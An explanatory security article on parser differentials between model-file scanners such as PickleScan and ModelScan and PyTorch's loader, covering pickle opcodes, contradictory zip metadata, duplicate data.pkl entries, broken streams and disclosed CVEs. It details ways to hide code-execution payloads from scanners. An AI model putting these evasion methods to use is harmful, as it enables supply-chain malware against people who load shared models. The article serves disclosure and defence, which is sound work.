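# Parser differentials between model file scanners and model loaders

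## What is a parser differential, and why does it matter for model files?

A model file, or checkpoint, stores the weights of a trained machine-learning model. In some formats it also holds instructions for rebuilding the Python objects that contained those weights. People share model files on public hubs, the largest of which, Hugging Face, hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026). Many of the files use pickle, Python's own format for saving objects, and a pickle can run arbitrary code when someone loads it. Hubs and companies therefore run scanners, programs that inspect a model file without running it and report whether it looks dangerous.

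The scanner is a separate program from the loader, the library function that later turns the file into a usable model, and each has its own code for reading the file. When two programs interpret the same bytes differently, security researchers call the disagreement a parser differential. *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, by Ali and Smith, points out that these bugs are hard to find, partly because each program may look free of bugs when examined alone. Because of a parser differential, a scanner can pass a model file that then runs an attacker's code on the machine of whoever loads it.

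Most new popular models use formats that cannot carry code, but pickle is still common enough to matter. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month. It found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories (9.3%), and the most popular of these files had 7.2 million monthly downloads. Hugging Face's own pickle scan had a valid result for 8,859 of the files but not for the other 685.

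### From a file on disk to running code

PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026) describes the contents of a file, such as checkpoint.pth, written with torch.save, the saving function of the PyTorch machine-learning library. Since version 1.6.0, torch.save has by default produced an uncompressed zip archive. Its main entry is data.pkl, a pickle of the saved object without its bulk numerical data. Those numbers are in a folder called data/, with one file for each storage (the block of memory behind one or more tensors, PyTorch's arrays of numbers). The archive also contains a short version record and a byteorder record.

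Qin and colleagues divide loading into three stages: the loader locates the pickle stream, an interpreter executes it, and the resulting objects form the model. For this file, torch.load in PyTorch 2.3 first checks the opening bytes to recognise a zip archive. It then finds data.pkl and passes it to the unpickler, the interpreter for pickle, which fetches the numbers from data/ as needed.

A pickle is a small program made of instructions called opcodes, which the unpickler executes in order, without loops or branches. Most opcodes push a value onto a stack or combine values already there, and the value on top of the stack at the end is the result.

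A harmless example shows how this can lead to running code. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* lists the bytes of a pickle that saves one object of the class `Data`, with a single attribute, `important_stuff`, set to the text "42". The table below shows the 62 bytes disassembled, except for seven MEMOIZE opcodes, which only store the top item of the stack for possible reuse.

| Byte | Opcode and argument | What the unpickler does |
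|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 4 | Notes that the stream uses version 4 of the pickle protocol |
| 2 | FRAME 51 | Treats the next 51 bytes as one block |
| 11 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `__main__` | Pushes this text, the name of a module |
| 22 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `Data` | Pushes this text, the name of a class |
| 29 | STACK_GLOBAL | Takes both names off the stack, imports `Data` from `__main__` and pushes the class |
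| 31 | EMPTY_TUPLE | Pushes an empty set of arguments |
| 32 | NEWOBJ | Takes the arguments and the class, creates an object of that class and pushes it |
| 34 | EMPTY_DICT | Pushes an empty dictionary |
| 36 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `important_stuff` | Pushes the attribute's name |
| 54 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `42` | Pushes the attribute's value |
| 59 | SETITEM | Takes the name and value and enters them in the dictionary |
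| 60 | BUILD | Takes the dictionary and sets the object's attributes from it |
| 61 | STOP | Ends the program and returns the object |

The opcodes at bytes 29 and 32 carry the risk. STACK_GLOBAL imports whatever the two preceding texts name, and the pickle format doesn't limit what they can name. An older opcode, GLOBAL, does the same with names that follow it directly in the stream. NEWOBJ only creates objects, but a related opcode, REDUCE, takes any function and calls it with arguments from the stack. An attacker can therefore make the unpickler import a function that runs operating-system commands and call it with any command. The part of the file that does this is called the payload. In principle, an import alone can be enough, because importing a Python module runs the code in it, as Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) notes.

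A scanner cannot simply forbid these opcodes, because honest files need them: rebuilding a saved tensor also means importing a function and calling it. What separates an honest file from a malicious one is mostly which functions it imports and what it does with them. (PyTorch's weights_only setting, the default since version 2.6, makes torch.load refuse imports outside an approved list. A later section takes it up.)

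### What a scanner does with the same file

A static scanner takes the same steps as the loader but stops before execution. It opens the zip archive, finds `data.pkl` and splits the pickle into opcodes. Hugging Face's import scan does the splitting with `pickletools.genops`, a function in Python's standard library that lists a pickle's opcodes and their arguments. Python's documentation recommends `pickletools` for files from untrusted sources because it disassembles a pickle without executing it.

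The scanner compiles a list of imported names from the opcodes. A GLOBAL instruction includes the names, but STACK_GLOBAL does not, so the scanner has to work out which two strings would be on top of the stack at that moment. Even a simple scanner must therefore imitate part of the unpickler, and it can do so incorrectly. For the example above, the correct list has one entry, `__main__ Data`.

The scanner then compares the names with either a denylist, which flags only imports known to be dangerous, or an allowlist, which flags everything except imports known to be safe. `__main__ Data` is a class made up for a demonstration, so it would be on neither list, and only a scanner using an allowlist would flag it.

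Three open-source scanners appear throughout the literature. PickleScan, by Matthieu Maitre, looks for suspicious imports in pickles and PyTorch's zip archives, using both an allowlist and a denylist. Hugging Face runs it on uploaded models. ModelScan, from the security company Protect AI, uses a denylist and also covers formats other than pickle. Fickling, from the security firm Trail of Bits, can translate a pickle back into readable Python, and since 2025 it has offered an allowlist designed for machine-learning files.

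The choice of list has a large effect on false alarms. Trail of Bits drew up its allowlist from 3,000 pickle files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that, in the company's own benchmark, Fickling caught every malicious file and cleared 99% of the clean ones. Qin and colleagues found that Fickling flagged 99.6% of the benign models it managed to scan, while PickleScan flagged about a quarter. The two tests used different files, and many of those in the later study had no Hugging Face scan result and may well be unusual. Still, the gap is wide enough that neither figure should be taken as typical of Fickling.

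### The definition

This comparison assumes that the scanner has the correct list of imports. *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025), by the security company JFrog, states that PickleScan must interpret files exactly as PyTorch would.

For a file *f*, let L(*f*) be the pickle operations that the loader would execute, and let S(*f*) be the operations that the scanner examined. An operation here means an opcode together with the values it acts on, so importing `Data` and importing a function that runs commands are different operations even though the opcode is the same. The dangerous case is an operation *x* for which

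*x* ∈ L(*f*) and *x* ∉ S(*f*), while the verdict on *f* raises no alarm.

An attacker who can produce such a gap puts the payload in it.

The condition applies in only one direction, so the scanner may examine operations that the loader would never execute. S(*f*) is then larger than necessary, and the worst result is a false alarm. A scanner that cannot determine which of two readings the loader will take can therefore safely examine both.

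L(*f*) also depends on the loader. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched machine-learning libraries for loading paths, the sequences of unpacking steps by which a loader gets from a file to a pickle stream. They found 22 that an attacker could exploit, in five libraries or families of libraries: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow/Keras and NeMo. It isn't always possible to tell from a file which loader its recipient will use, because files with the same extension can have different internal structures. A scanner that agreed perfectly with torch.load could still disagree with Joblib's loader about the same bytes. A differential is therefore a property of a pair of programs, and any claim that a scanner has none should name the loader it was compared with.

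The verdict in the definition is the decision that someone acts on, which may differ from the scanner's output. PickleScan's documentation, *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists three exit codes, the numbers the program returns to its caller: 0 when it found no malware, 1 when it found some, and 2 when the scan failed. Protect AI's *ModelScan* has another code for when it received no file of a type it supports. A system that blocks the file on any code except 0 fails closed, while one that blocks only on 1 fails open and lets through every file that the scanner could not finish scanning.

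### Aborted scans, misread content and unexamined content

The gap between L(*f*) and S(*f*) can open in three ways.

In an aborted scan, an error stops the scanner but not the loader. JFrog reported an example in PickleScan (CVE-2025-10156). Each file in a zip archive has a CRC, a short checksum for detecting accidental damage. PickleScan opened archives with Python's standard zip module, which raises an error when a CRC does not match. PyTorch's builds disable that check, so a wrong CRC ended the scan but did not affect torch.load. PickleScan's maintainers fixed the defect in version 0.0.31, in September 2025.

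Accuracy scores can hide scans that never finish. Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond F1*, ran ModelScan on a synthetic collection of 145 groups of pickle and PyTorch files. It reached a verdict on 67 groups, and every one of those verdicts was correct, so that its precision and recall both came out at 100%. On the other 78 it returned an incomplete result, and 48 of those groups were malicious. (Their category covers any scan that ended without a judgement, whether or not a parser differential was the cause.)

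Fickling and a fourth scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all 48. But ModelAudit also flagged 60 of the 65 benign groups, and Fickling flagged all 50 of the benign groups on which it gave a verdict. These results are therefore weak evidence for running several scanners, since a tool that flags nearly everything will also flag what another tool missed.

When a scanner misreads content, it finishes without error but has examined different bytes from those the loader uses. Suppose an archive is ambiguous about which bytes make up data.pkl, and the scanner reads one set while the loader reads another. The scan report would list one scanned file and no dangerous imports, which would be accurate for the bytes the scanner read. Failing closed doesn't help here, because the scan produces no error for the surrounding system to detect.

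It is hard to say how common silent misreadings are inside pickle streams. Python has no official specification for pickle and ships with three separate implementations, two that load pickles and the pickletools module that most scanners rely on. Applegate and Kellas fed all three the same randomly generated pickles and found 14 disagreements. In 13 of them, at least one implementation raised an error where another did not, and the remaining one was a difference in the values produced. This does not show that aborted scans are the main worry, because they could compare stored values only between the two loading implementations. Since pickletools parses a pickle without storing those values, the experiment would have missed any case where it decoded an argument differently from the loader without raising an error.

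The remaining form is unexamined content, where the scanner never opens a part of the file that the loader opens. This usually happens when the pickle stream is inside a container, meaning an archive or compression format. PyTorch can find a pickle inside a tar archive as well as a zip archive, and Joblib reads files in several compression formats, including gzip, bz2 and lzma. A scanner with no code for one of these formats cannot examine the pickle inside. Depending on the tool, the user may not learn that the file was skipped. ModelScan, for example, lists skipped files only when the user passes an extra option.

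These headings describe what a scanner does with a file, so the same file can fall under different headings for different scanners. If a scanner doesn't recognize a container, it may crash, or it may skip the container and report success.

### Unrecognised functions

A scanner can also parse a file correctly and still miss the payload, because it identifies the import but doesn't recognise it as dangerous. In the notation above, the operation is in both L(*f*) and S(*f*), and the fault lies in the scanner's list of dangerous operations. *The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, draws a similar distinction among input-handling bugs in general, separating parser differentials from checks that are inadequate for their purpose. Liu and colleagues do so for model files, treating the ways of loading a model and the functions a pickle can abuse as separate attack surfaces.

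JFrog's report contains an example of this too, CVE-2025-10157, which the maintainers fixed in the same release as the CRC defect. PickleScan's denylist included Python's asyncio package, which can start other programs. But PickleScan compared full module names, so an import from a module inside asyncio did not match the entry, and the scanner rated it "suspicious" instead of "dangerous". Trail of Bits showed the same weakness on Hugging Face in 2025. It uploaded a test file with a dangerous import that was on none of the scanners' lists, and no scanner flagged it.

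A few pickle import opcodes are a borderline case. They identify the object to import only by a number, which Python looks up in a table at load time. A scanner can read the number correctly and still miss the import if it doesn't know which object the number will refer to. The definition above counts the imported object as part of the operation, so this is a differential, though one could reasonably classify it differently.

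The two problems need different fixes. A longer denylist would have caught the import that Trail of Bits uploaded, and an allowlist would have caught it even if nobody had thought of that function beforehand. Neither list fixes a parser differential, because a scanner can only check names it has extracted. The imports that the scanner reported show which problem caused it to miss a file. In the asyncio case, the scanner reported the offending import but gave it too mild a label, while in the CRC case, PickleScan stopped before it could report any imports from the archive.

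## How can a zip archive read differently to a scanner and to PyTorch?

PyTorch saves checkpoints as zip archives by default, so a scanner has to unpack a zip before it can examine any pickle. A zip archive stores several facts about each of its members (the files inside it) more than once, and the format allows the copies to contradict each other. When they do, a program may raise an error or use one of the copies, and programs differ in which copy they use. Scanners written in Python generally rely on zipfile, the zip module in Python's standard library. PyTorch's own reader uses a small C library named miniz.

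### What a zip archive contains

A simple archive has the following layout, from the first byte to the last.

| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Local header of `data.pkl` | Name, flags, CRC and size of the member |
| Contents of `data.pkl` | The pickle stream |
| Local header and contents of each further member | The same, member by member |
| Central directory | One entry per member, with the name, flags, CRC and size again, plus the position of the local header |
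| End record | The position and size of the central directory |

Programs usually read a zip archive from back to front. As heise online's *Archive abysses* explains, they find the end record by its fixed signature, read the central directory's position and size from it, and follow each directory entry to a local header. The directory comes after the files so that a program can write the archive in one pass. Comments in PyTorch's *inline_container.h* list this as a design requirement for checkpoints, meaning that the writer should never have to go back and update values it has already written.

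Because a zip archive describes each member in both a local header and the directory, someone with a damaged archive can rebuild either one from the other, according to slides at gynvael.coldwind.pl, a security researcher's site. The slides also show that members can be in any order, with bytes that no entry points to between them, because directory entries are pointers. Some programs ignore the end record and read the local headers from the start of the file.

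CrowdStrike's *Preventing Exploitation of the ZIP File Format* notes that zip allows two files with the same name in the same place, which file systems generally don't. It also warns that an archive can confuse a parser if a file's name in the local header differs from its name in the directory entry.

According to the comments in that header file, PyTorch always writes ZIP64, an extension of the format for very large archives. ZIP64 has an additional end record with room for larger numbers, so the position of the directory can also appear twice. PyTorch also pads each member so that its contents start at a multiple of 64 bytes, which lets a program map the file into memory and use the tensors in place. The padding goes into the "extra field", an optional part of the local header after the name. A loader can skip this field, but a general-purpose zip program may try to interpret it.

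### How the two readers use these records

zipfile makes its checks at three different times. When a program opens an archive, zipfile finds the end record and parses the whole central directory. When the program opens a member, zipfile goes to the local header, compares the name there with the one in the directory, and looks at the member's flags. As the program reads the contents, zipfile computes their CRC, and at the end of the member it compares the result with the value in the directory. If any of these checks fails, zipfile raises an exception (Python's mechanism for signalling an error), and a scanner without code to handle that exception stops.

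In PyTorch 2.6.0, *inline_container.cc* first uses the miniz library to parse the central directory. It takes the name of the archive's top folder from the first member listed, then reads the version record to check that it supports the file. To get `data.pkl`, it uses miniz to find the member with that folder and name, looks up the member's size, allocates that much memory and extracts the contents into it. Another function in the same file finds where a member's contents begin. It uses only the lengths of the name and extra field from the local header, to skip past them, and doesn't look at the name itself.

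PyTorch is stricter than zipfile in some ways. It rejects archives whose members are not inside a folder and archives that have no version record, while zipfile accepts both. An attacker instead looks for a check that zipfile makes and PyTorch omits.

The two programs also differ in how much of the archive they open. A scanner has to examine every member that might be a pickle, while torch.load looks up `data.pkl` and the tensor data by name and doesn't need to open anything else. A fault in any other member can therefore stop a scanner without affecting the load.

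### Three checks that stopped PickleScan

Researchers have published three PickleScan defects of this kind, each with a CVE number (the public identifier for a disclosed vulnerability). In all three, zipfile raised an exception and PickleScan could not continue.

*CVE-2025-1944*, an advisory from the software supply-chain security company Sonatype, describes the simplest case, a PyTorch archive in which the name of `data.pkl` in its local header differed slightly from its name in the archive's directory. When PickleScan tried to open the file, Python's zipfile module compared the two names and raised a BadZipFile error, which crashed PickleScan before it had examined the pickle. torch.load found `data.pkl` through the directory without comparing the names, and loaded the model. The defect affected every version of PickleScan before 0.0.23.

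That release also fixed CVE-2025-1945, which involved the flag bits stored for each member of a zip archive. Three of these bits indicate encryption, strong encryption, and compressed patch data. zipfile raises an exception when it opens an encrypted member without a password, or a member marked with either of the other two features, which it doesn't support. OSV's *Zip Flag Bit Exploit Crashes Picklescan But Not PyTorch* (2025), an entry in a public database of open-source vulnerabilities, reports that setting any one of these three bits could end PickleScan's scan, while torch.load still loaded the archive.

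The advisory says the bypass works because torch.load ignores the altered flags, but its test supports a narrower claim. The test archive had the flags on an extra member, `bad_file.pkl`, alongside an ordinary `data.pkl`. Judging by PyTorch's reader code, torch.load would never have opened the extra member. The test therefore shows that one member with altered flags could stop PickleScan from scanning a whole archive, including the `data.pkl` that PyTorch would then execute. The test doesn't show what PyTorch does when `data.pkl` itself has those flags, but the danger to the scanner's users is much the same either way.

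PickleScan fixed the flag problem by using a more tolerant reader. Miggo's *CVE-2025-1945* describes how the patch replaced zipfile's standard class for reading archives with RelaxedZipFile, a modified version of that class. When RelaxedZipFile opens a member, it checks the local header's signature, then skips the name and the extra field to reach the contents, which is close to what PyTorch does.

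That repair didn't fix the CRC defect from the previous section, CVE-2025-10156, because zipfile doesn't compare CRCs until it reads a member's contents. OSV's *Picklescan* (2025) reports that a user still saw an error message about the zip file and no scan results. JFrog, which discovered the defect, blanked the CRCs in the 33 directory entries of a model already known to be malicious, and PickleScan returned an error instead of detecting the attack. JFrog reported the defect on 29 June 2025, and version 0.0.31 fixed it on 2 September. The OSV entry suggests a patch that leaves RelaxedZipFile with no expected CRC, so that it skips the comparison.

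PyTorch skips the comparison because of a build option, MINIZ_DISABLE_ZIP_READER_CRC32_CHECKS. In version 2.6.0, the build file *Dependencies.cmake* turns this option on by default for everything except mobile builds, so anyone who wants the check back has to recompile PyTorch. Advisories have sometimes understated this. For example, JFrog's *XRAY-720938* (2025) says that PyTorch "may be configured to ignore CRC errors", which sounds like a choice that some users make.

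PyTorch's developers dropped the CRC check in 2020, while preparing to make zip the default format. According to davidriazati's commit message in *Fix some bugs with zipfile serialization*, they did so because miniz had reported a wrong CRC in a file that zipinfo and unzip, two common command-line tools, accepted. So the differential that JFrog found in 2025 goes back to an earlier case in which zip programs gave different results for a file that nobody suspected of being malicious.

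Wrong CRCs also occur in ordinary models. The example in the OSV entry is jina-embeddings-v2-base-en, a public model on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face's own PickleScan check ended in an error on it. More such files are likely, because PyTorch 2.6.0 has an option to skip computing CRCs when it saves a model. JFrog advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason, but an organisation that followed this advice using a PickleScan version before 0.0.31 would have removed the Jina model.

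None of the three defects made PickleScan report that a malicious file was clean. JFrog's advisory calls the file "incorrectly considered safe", but its steps for reproducing the defect end in an error message. A malicious file gets through only if a person or an automated system treats the failed scan as a pass. That may be why the published severity ratings vary so much. OSV rates the flag defect 5.3 out of 10, while GitLab's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) rates it 9.8 under an older version of the same scoring system. The CRC defect, which has almost the same effect, is rated 9.3 in OSV.

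### Six more exceptions in zipfile

Liu and colleagues searched for such cases by listing the places where PickleScan, ModelScan and the libraries they depend on raise or handle exceptions. For each place, they tried to build a model file that would trigger the exception, and they kept only the cases in which the machine-learning library still loaded the file and ran the payload. They found nine such exceptions, six of them in zipfile.

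| Irregularity in the archive | Effect in zipfile |
|---|---|
| The signature of the end record appears twice | Rejects the file as not being a zip archive |
| The recorded length of `data.pkl` is wrong | Raises an error while reading the member |
| An entry in the central directory has the wrong signature | Rejects the directory |
| The end records describe an archive that spans several disks | Refuses it, since zipfile doesn't support archives in several parts |
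| A member has a malformed extra field | Rejects the field as corrupt |
| A member requires version 6.4 of the zip format or later | Refuses it as too new |

All six errors stopped each of the four scanners in the study, including PickleScan 0.0.26, which already had the tolerant reader, RelaxedZipFile. RelaxedZipFile changed how PickleScan opens a member, so it could not have helped with five of the errors, which occur earlier, when the standard zipfile code parses the end record and the directory. The sixth, the wrong length, causes trouble only once reading has begun, as a wrong CRC does.

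Some of these irregularities, such as the reference to several disks, involve features that model files hardly ever use. A strict general-purpose library has good reason to reject them, since it isn't written for any particular use of the archive. A model scanner, however, has the specific task of finding whatever torch.load would execute, and torch.load may still load a pickle from an archive that zipfile rejects.

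### Two copies of `data.pkl`

A search for exceptions misses files that load without raising any. *modelscan .pt zip-parser differential (Python zipfile vs torch miniz)* describes archives that ModelScan and PyTorch both read successfully, but the two programs take `data.pkl` from different places. It is an undated bug report that an individual user, EnigmaConsultant, posted on Hugging Face after testing ModelScan 0.8.8 against PyTorch 2.12.0.

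In outline, the central directory of such a file looks like this.

| Name in the directory | What the entry points to | Program that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `archive/data.pkl` | A pickle with a payload | torch.load |
| `archive/data.pkl` | A harmless pickle | ModelScan |
| `archive/version` | The version record | torch.load |

A repeated name makes zipfile and miniz read an archive differently only if some of its other metadata is also inconsistent, because the two handle that inconsistency differently. The report also describes a variant in which one file contains two complete archives, one harmless and one harmful, and each program reads a different one.

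ModelScan reported no issues or errors for these files and counted `data.pkl` as scanned. `torch.load` then ran the payload, which wrote a marker file to disk as proof. The load used `weights_only=False`, so the result applies to code that turns off PyTorch's default restriction or runs a version older than 2.6.

This is one person's bug report, but its control tests make it more convincing. ModelScan flagged the same payload as critical in an ordinary archive, which rules out a failure to recognise the payload. When the author reversed the inconsistency, the results also reversed, with ModelScan raising an alarm and torch.load reading the harmless copy. When the author made the metadata consistent but kept the repeated name, both programs read the harmless copy, so the difference came from the inconsistency rather than the duplicate name.

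PyTorch's source code is consistent with this account. Its reader looks up a member by name through miniz and uses whichever one miniz returns, without checking for duplicate names in the directory. But only one person ran the tests, with one combination of software versions, and no public fix or reply from ModelScan's maintainers was evident by early December 2026.

According to the same report, the problem doesn't affect `.keras` and `.npz` files, which are also zip archives. The libraries that load them use Python's zipfile, as ModelScan does, so the scanner and loader read them the same way. The report doesn't cover PickleScan, which should get the same comparison because its RelaxedZipFile inherits central directory handling from zipfile.

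### Why a misreading is harder to notice

A company can count and investigate aborted scans because each one leaves an error message and missing results. If the scanner instead misreads the content, the scan finishes without an error, so there is no failure to count and nothing to trigger a fail-closed policy, which blocks files whose scans fail.

Users are also less likely to find this defect by chance than the CRC defect, which anyone would have come across by running PickleScan on the Jina model, an ordinary public file. torch.save would not normally write two copies of `data.pkl` with inconsistent metadata, so users are unlikely to meet such a file unless somebody made it on purpose, in which case the scanner will report it as safe.

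Even a suspicious user who unpacks the archive to inspect `data.pkl` by hand could be misled. They would probably use Python or a standard unzip program, and if that program reads the archive the same way as the scanner, they will find the harmless pickle and conclude that the scanner was right. To see the payload, they have to extract the file with PyTorch's own reader. The ModelScan report demonstrates the problem by reading `data.pkl` once through zipfile and once through PyTorch, then comparing the opening bytes.

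### Disagreements among zip parsers in general

The author's comparison of two readers is a small example of differential testing. Applegate and Kellas describe this method as giving the same input to two or more implementations of a format and treating any difference in the results as a potential bug. The tester doesn't need to know which result is correct, so the method suits formats with a vague specification or none. It can find silent misreadings as well as crashes if the test compares what the programs extracted and not only whether they succeeded.

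*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares zip parsers on a large scale. It argues that parsers differ because the official specification is imprecise and can be interpreted in different ways. The paper's tool, *ZipDiff*, is a fuzzer, a program that automatically generates large numbers of unusual inputs. It passes each generated archive to 50 zip parsers across 19 programming languages. Each parser runs in its own isolated container and unpacks the archive into its own folder, and the fuzzer then compares the folders.

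The fuzzer's documentation recommends at least 128 GB of memory, mainly because 50 programs unpack the same files at once. You et al. ran three versions of the fuzzer for five days each to measure how much each part of its design contributed. They also wrote a program that constructs sample archives for every kind of ambiguity in the paper, and another that counts the kinds that affect each pair of parsers.

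Fifty parsers make 1,225 pairs, and almost every pair interpreted at least some archives differently. You et al. sorted the causes into 14 types in three categories, and 10 of the types were new. We should therefore expect problems like the one in the ModelScan report. A scanner and a loader that use different zip parsers will probably read some archives differently unless somebody has worked to prevent it.

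In the study's practical attacks, as in attacks on model files, one program approves an archive and another uses it. An email gateway can find nothing wrong with an attachment and deliver it to a recipient whose software unpacks different contents. In Spring Boot, a framework for Java applications, an attacker could alter a signed archive nested inside another and still pass the signature check. Other examples involved office documents and extensions for the VS Code editor, both of which are zip archives. Gmail and two other companies paid the researchers for their reports, and the work led to CVEs for the Go programming language, LibreOffice and Spring Boot.

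Python packaging tools have had the same problem. Astral's *uv security advisory* describes two differentials between other common zip parsers and the one in uv, a program that installs Python packages. An attacker could have built a package that installed one set of files through uv and another through pip, Python's standard installer. The advisory adds that the differentials could also hide a payload from a security scanner. Astral fixed both in version 0.8.6. A white paper on archive formats by Alpha-Omega (2025) discusses this case and nine other CVEs in zip and tar handling, the oldest from 2007.

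General studies like these can't show how a particular scanner compares with PyTorch, partly because PyTorch uses a modified version of miniz. *miniz for pytorch.patch*, which the Linux distribution PantherX uses to build PyTorch, makes several changes to the library, including a new setting that skips computing CRCs. This setting is separate from the build option that turns off CRC checks on reading. A scanner that agreed with standard miniz on every archive could still disagree with torch.load, for instance about a file with a wrong CRC.

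## How can a pickle stream run its payload and still defeat the scanner?

A scanner that opens the archive correctly and finds the right `data.pkl` still has to read the pickle as the unpickler would. The unpickler executes each opcode as soon as it reads it. Trail of Bits describes pickle as a streaming format, meaning a program can start building an object while the rest of the pickle is still arriving over a network. The unpickler doesn't first check that the stream is complete, and it can't undo the effects of earlier opcodes if a later one fails.

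The unpickler executes opcodes as it reads them, but a scanner may first split the whole stream into opcodes and look for dangerous imports only if that succeeds. The difference doesn't matter for an intact file. If the stream breaks partway through, however, the unpickler has already executed everything before the break, while the scanner has an error and no list of imports. An attacker can therefore put the payload near the start, where it runs even if the rest of the stream is broken.

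The set L(*f*) in the definition of a parser differential therefore includes every operation the unpickler executes before an error, even when the load fails.

### The nullifAI files

In February 2025, the software security company ReversingLabs described streams of this kind in two Hugging Face repositories, glockr1/ballr7 and one under the account who-r-u0000. Hugging Face's scans had not marked the models in either repository as unsafe. ReversingLabs listed four malicious files, two from each repository, and named the technique nullifAI.

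When the researchers extracted and disassembled the pickles, they found the payload at the beginning. It was a reverse shell, a program that connects from the victim's machine to the attacker's and lets the attacker run commands on the victim's machine. This one adapted to the victim's operating system and connected to a fixed IP address. The stream broke shortly after the payload, so the researchers' tools could not decompile the rest of the object.

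ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025 to Hugging Face, which removed them in less than 24 hours. Hugging Face also changed PickleScan to identify threats in broken pickles.

ReversingLabs thinks PickleScan probably didn't flag these files because the attackers had packed them in the 7z format instead of zip, so the broken streams may not be why they got through. By default torch.load can't open a 7z file either, so a victim would have had to unpack the model some other way. ReversingLabs thought the repositories looked more like a test of a new method than a working campaign.

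The company sells a competing scanner, which did flag the files for running code, starting processes and using the network. Its criticism of PickleScan doesn't depend on that comparison, because the researchers also tested broken streams separately with harmless files that anyone could reproduce.

### A valid file and a broken one

The researchers made a valid pickle that creates a text file, `my_file.txt`, when loaded. They then made a copy with one extra byte, a BINUNICODE opcode just before the final STOP.

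BINUNICODE makes the unpickler read four bytes as the length of a piece of text, then read the text itself. In the altered copy, only one byte follows BINUNICODE, the one that used to be STOP. The unpickler reads it as the first byte of the length and runs out of data.

The table follows the broken copy from start to finish. ReversingLabs doesn't list every opcode, so the first three rows show how a pickle usually calls a function.

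| Next in the stream | The unpickler | PickleScan before the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Opcodes that import a function | Imports it and pushes it onto the stack | Parses them, with nothing reported yet |
| Opcodes that supply its arguments | Pushes the arguments | Parses them |
| REDUCE | Calls the function, which creates `my_file.txt` | Parses it |
| The inserted BINUNICODE | Runs out of data and raises an error | Runs out of data and raises an error |
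| The byte that was STOP | Has already used it as part of a length | Has already used it as part of a length |
| Outcome | The load fails, but `my_file.txt` is on the disk | An error message and no warning about dangerous functions |

With the valid file, PickleScan issued the expected warning. So it recognised the function as dangerous, and the extra byte alone made the difference.

The scanner and the loader interpret every byte of the broken file the same way and fail at the same place, but by then the loader has already run the payload. ReversingLabs explains that PickleScan first validated a pickle and ran the security scan only if the pickle passed.

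A scanner can avoid this failure. `pickletools.genops`, the Python function that splits a pickle into opcodes, yields them one at a time, so a scanner can record each import as it appears and keep the record if an error follows. In the broken file, the dangerous import comes well before the error, so the record would include it.

The scanner should still report the error along with the imports it found, because its parser sometimes rejects a byte that the loader accepts, and the payload may come after that byte. One dangerous import in a partial list is enough reason to block a file, but the scanner shouldn't approve a file just because it found none before the error.

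### Unknown opcodes

ModelScan had a closely related defect. When it met an opcode it didn't know, it raised an exception and stopped analysing the pickle. This is one of nine exceptions that Liu and colleagues found, and their paper lists it for ModelScan alone. Three of the nine, including this one, concern reading pickles, and the other six are in Python's zip module. The paper calls the technique exception-oriented programming, but the version published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026 renames it exception-directed programming.

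Python's unpickler also rejects unknown opcodes, but only after executing everything before them. For a scanner, an unknown opcode is therefore much like the extra byte in the ReversingLabs test. The study used ModelScan 0.8.5 and PickleScan 0.0.26. That PickleScan version dates to April 2025, according to piwheels, an archive of Python packages. This was a few months after ReversingLabs contacted Hugging Face, so the repair for broken streams may be why PickleScan wasn't affected.

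### The search for STACK_GLOBAL's arguments

A complete stream that loads without error can also stop a scanner if the scanner simulates the unpickler incorrectly. One such mistake affected the STACK_GLOBAL opcode, which imports an object whose module and name are on the stack.

The unpickler keeps a stack and takes the top two values from it. According to Liu and colleagues, PickleScan and ModelScan instead looked back through the preceding opcodes until they found two values, which they took to be the module and the name.

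The harmless pickle disassembled in the first section shows how the search normally works. Its opcodes are numbered here in order from 0, including the MEMOIZE opcodes that the earlier table left out.

| Position | Opcode | Role in the search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | PROTO 4 | Outside the range of the search |
| 1 | FRAME 51 | Not reached |
| 2 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `__main__` | Supplies the module, which ends the search |
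| 3 | MEMOIZE | Skipped |
| 4 | SHORT_BINUNICODE `Data` | Supplies the name |
| 5 | MEMOIZE | Skipped |
| 6 | STACK_GLOBAL | Starting point |

If STACK_GLOBAL was at position *n*, the scanners checked positions from *n* − 1 down to 1, but never position 0. This made no difference for files that Python itself writes, because Python always begins a pickle that uses STACK_GLOBAL with PROTO, which is never an argument.

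The unpickler doesn't require a PROTO opcode, so one of the two strings could be at position 0. When it was, the scanners found only the other string. Their code required exactly two values, so it raised an exception and the scan ended. The unpickler had both values on its stack and performed the import as usual.

Keeping a partial list of imports would not have helped here, because the scanner failed at the very import that it needed to report.

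OSV's *GHSA-9gvj-pp9x-gcfr* (2025), the advisory for this defect, recommends extending the search by one position to include position 0. PickleScan's maintainers fixed the defect in version 0.0.27, in August 2025. According to the advisory, the defect also affected ModelScan and Hugging Face's online scanner.

The defect had no CVE number until June 2026, when OSV listed it as *CVE-2025-71325* (2026). An organisation that checks its software only against CVE lists could have kept running an affected version for ten months without a warning.

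ModelScan reports this failure in a way that makes it easy to miss. According to *Modelscan EOP Bypass PoC*, an undated report posted on Hugging Face, a general-purpose error handler catches the exception and records a scanner error, which ModelScan counts separately from security issues. The program then prints "No issues found!" A person who reads only that line, or a script that counts only issues, will treat the failed scan as a pass.

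The two scanners probably share the mistake because they share code. ModelScan 0.8.1 includes a change carried over from PickleScan and submitted from the account of PickleScan's author, according to a copy of the release notes kept by the security company Safety CLI. Running both tools therefore gives less protection than running two scanners written independently.

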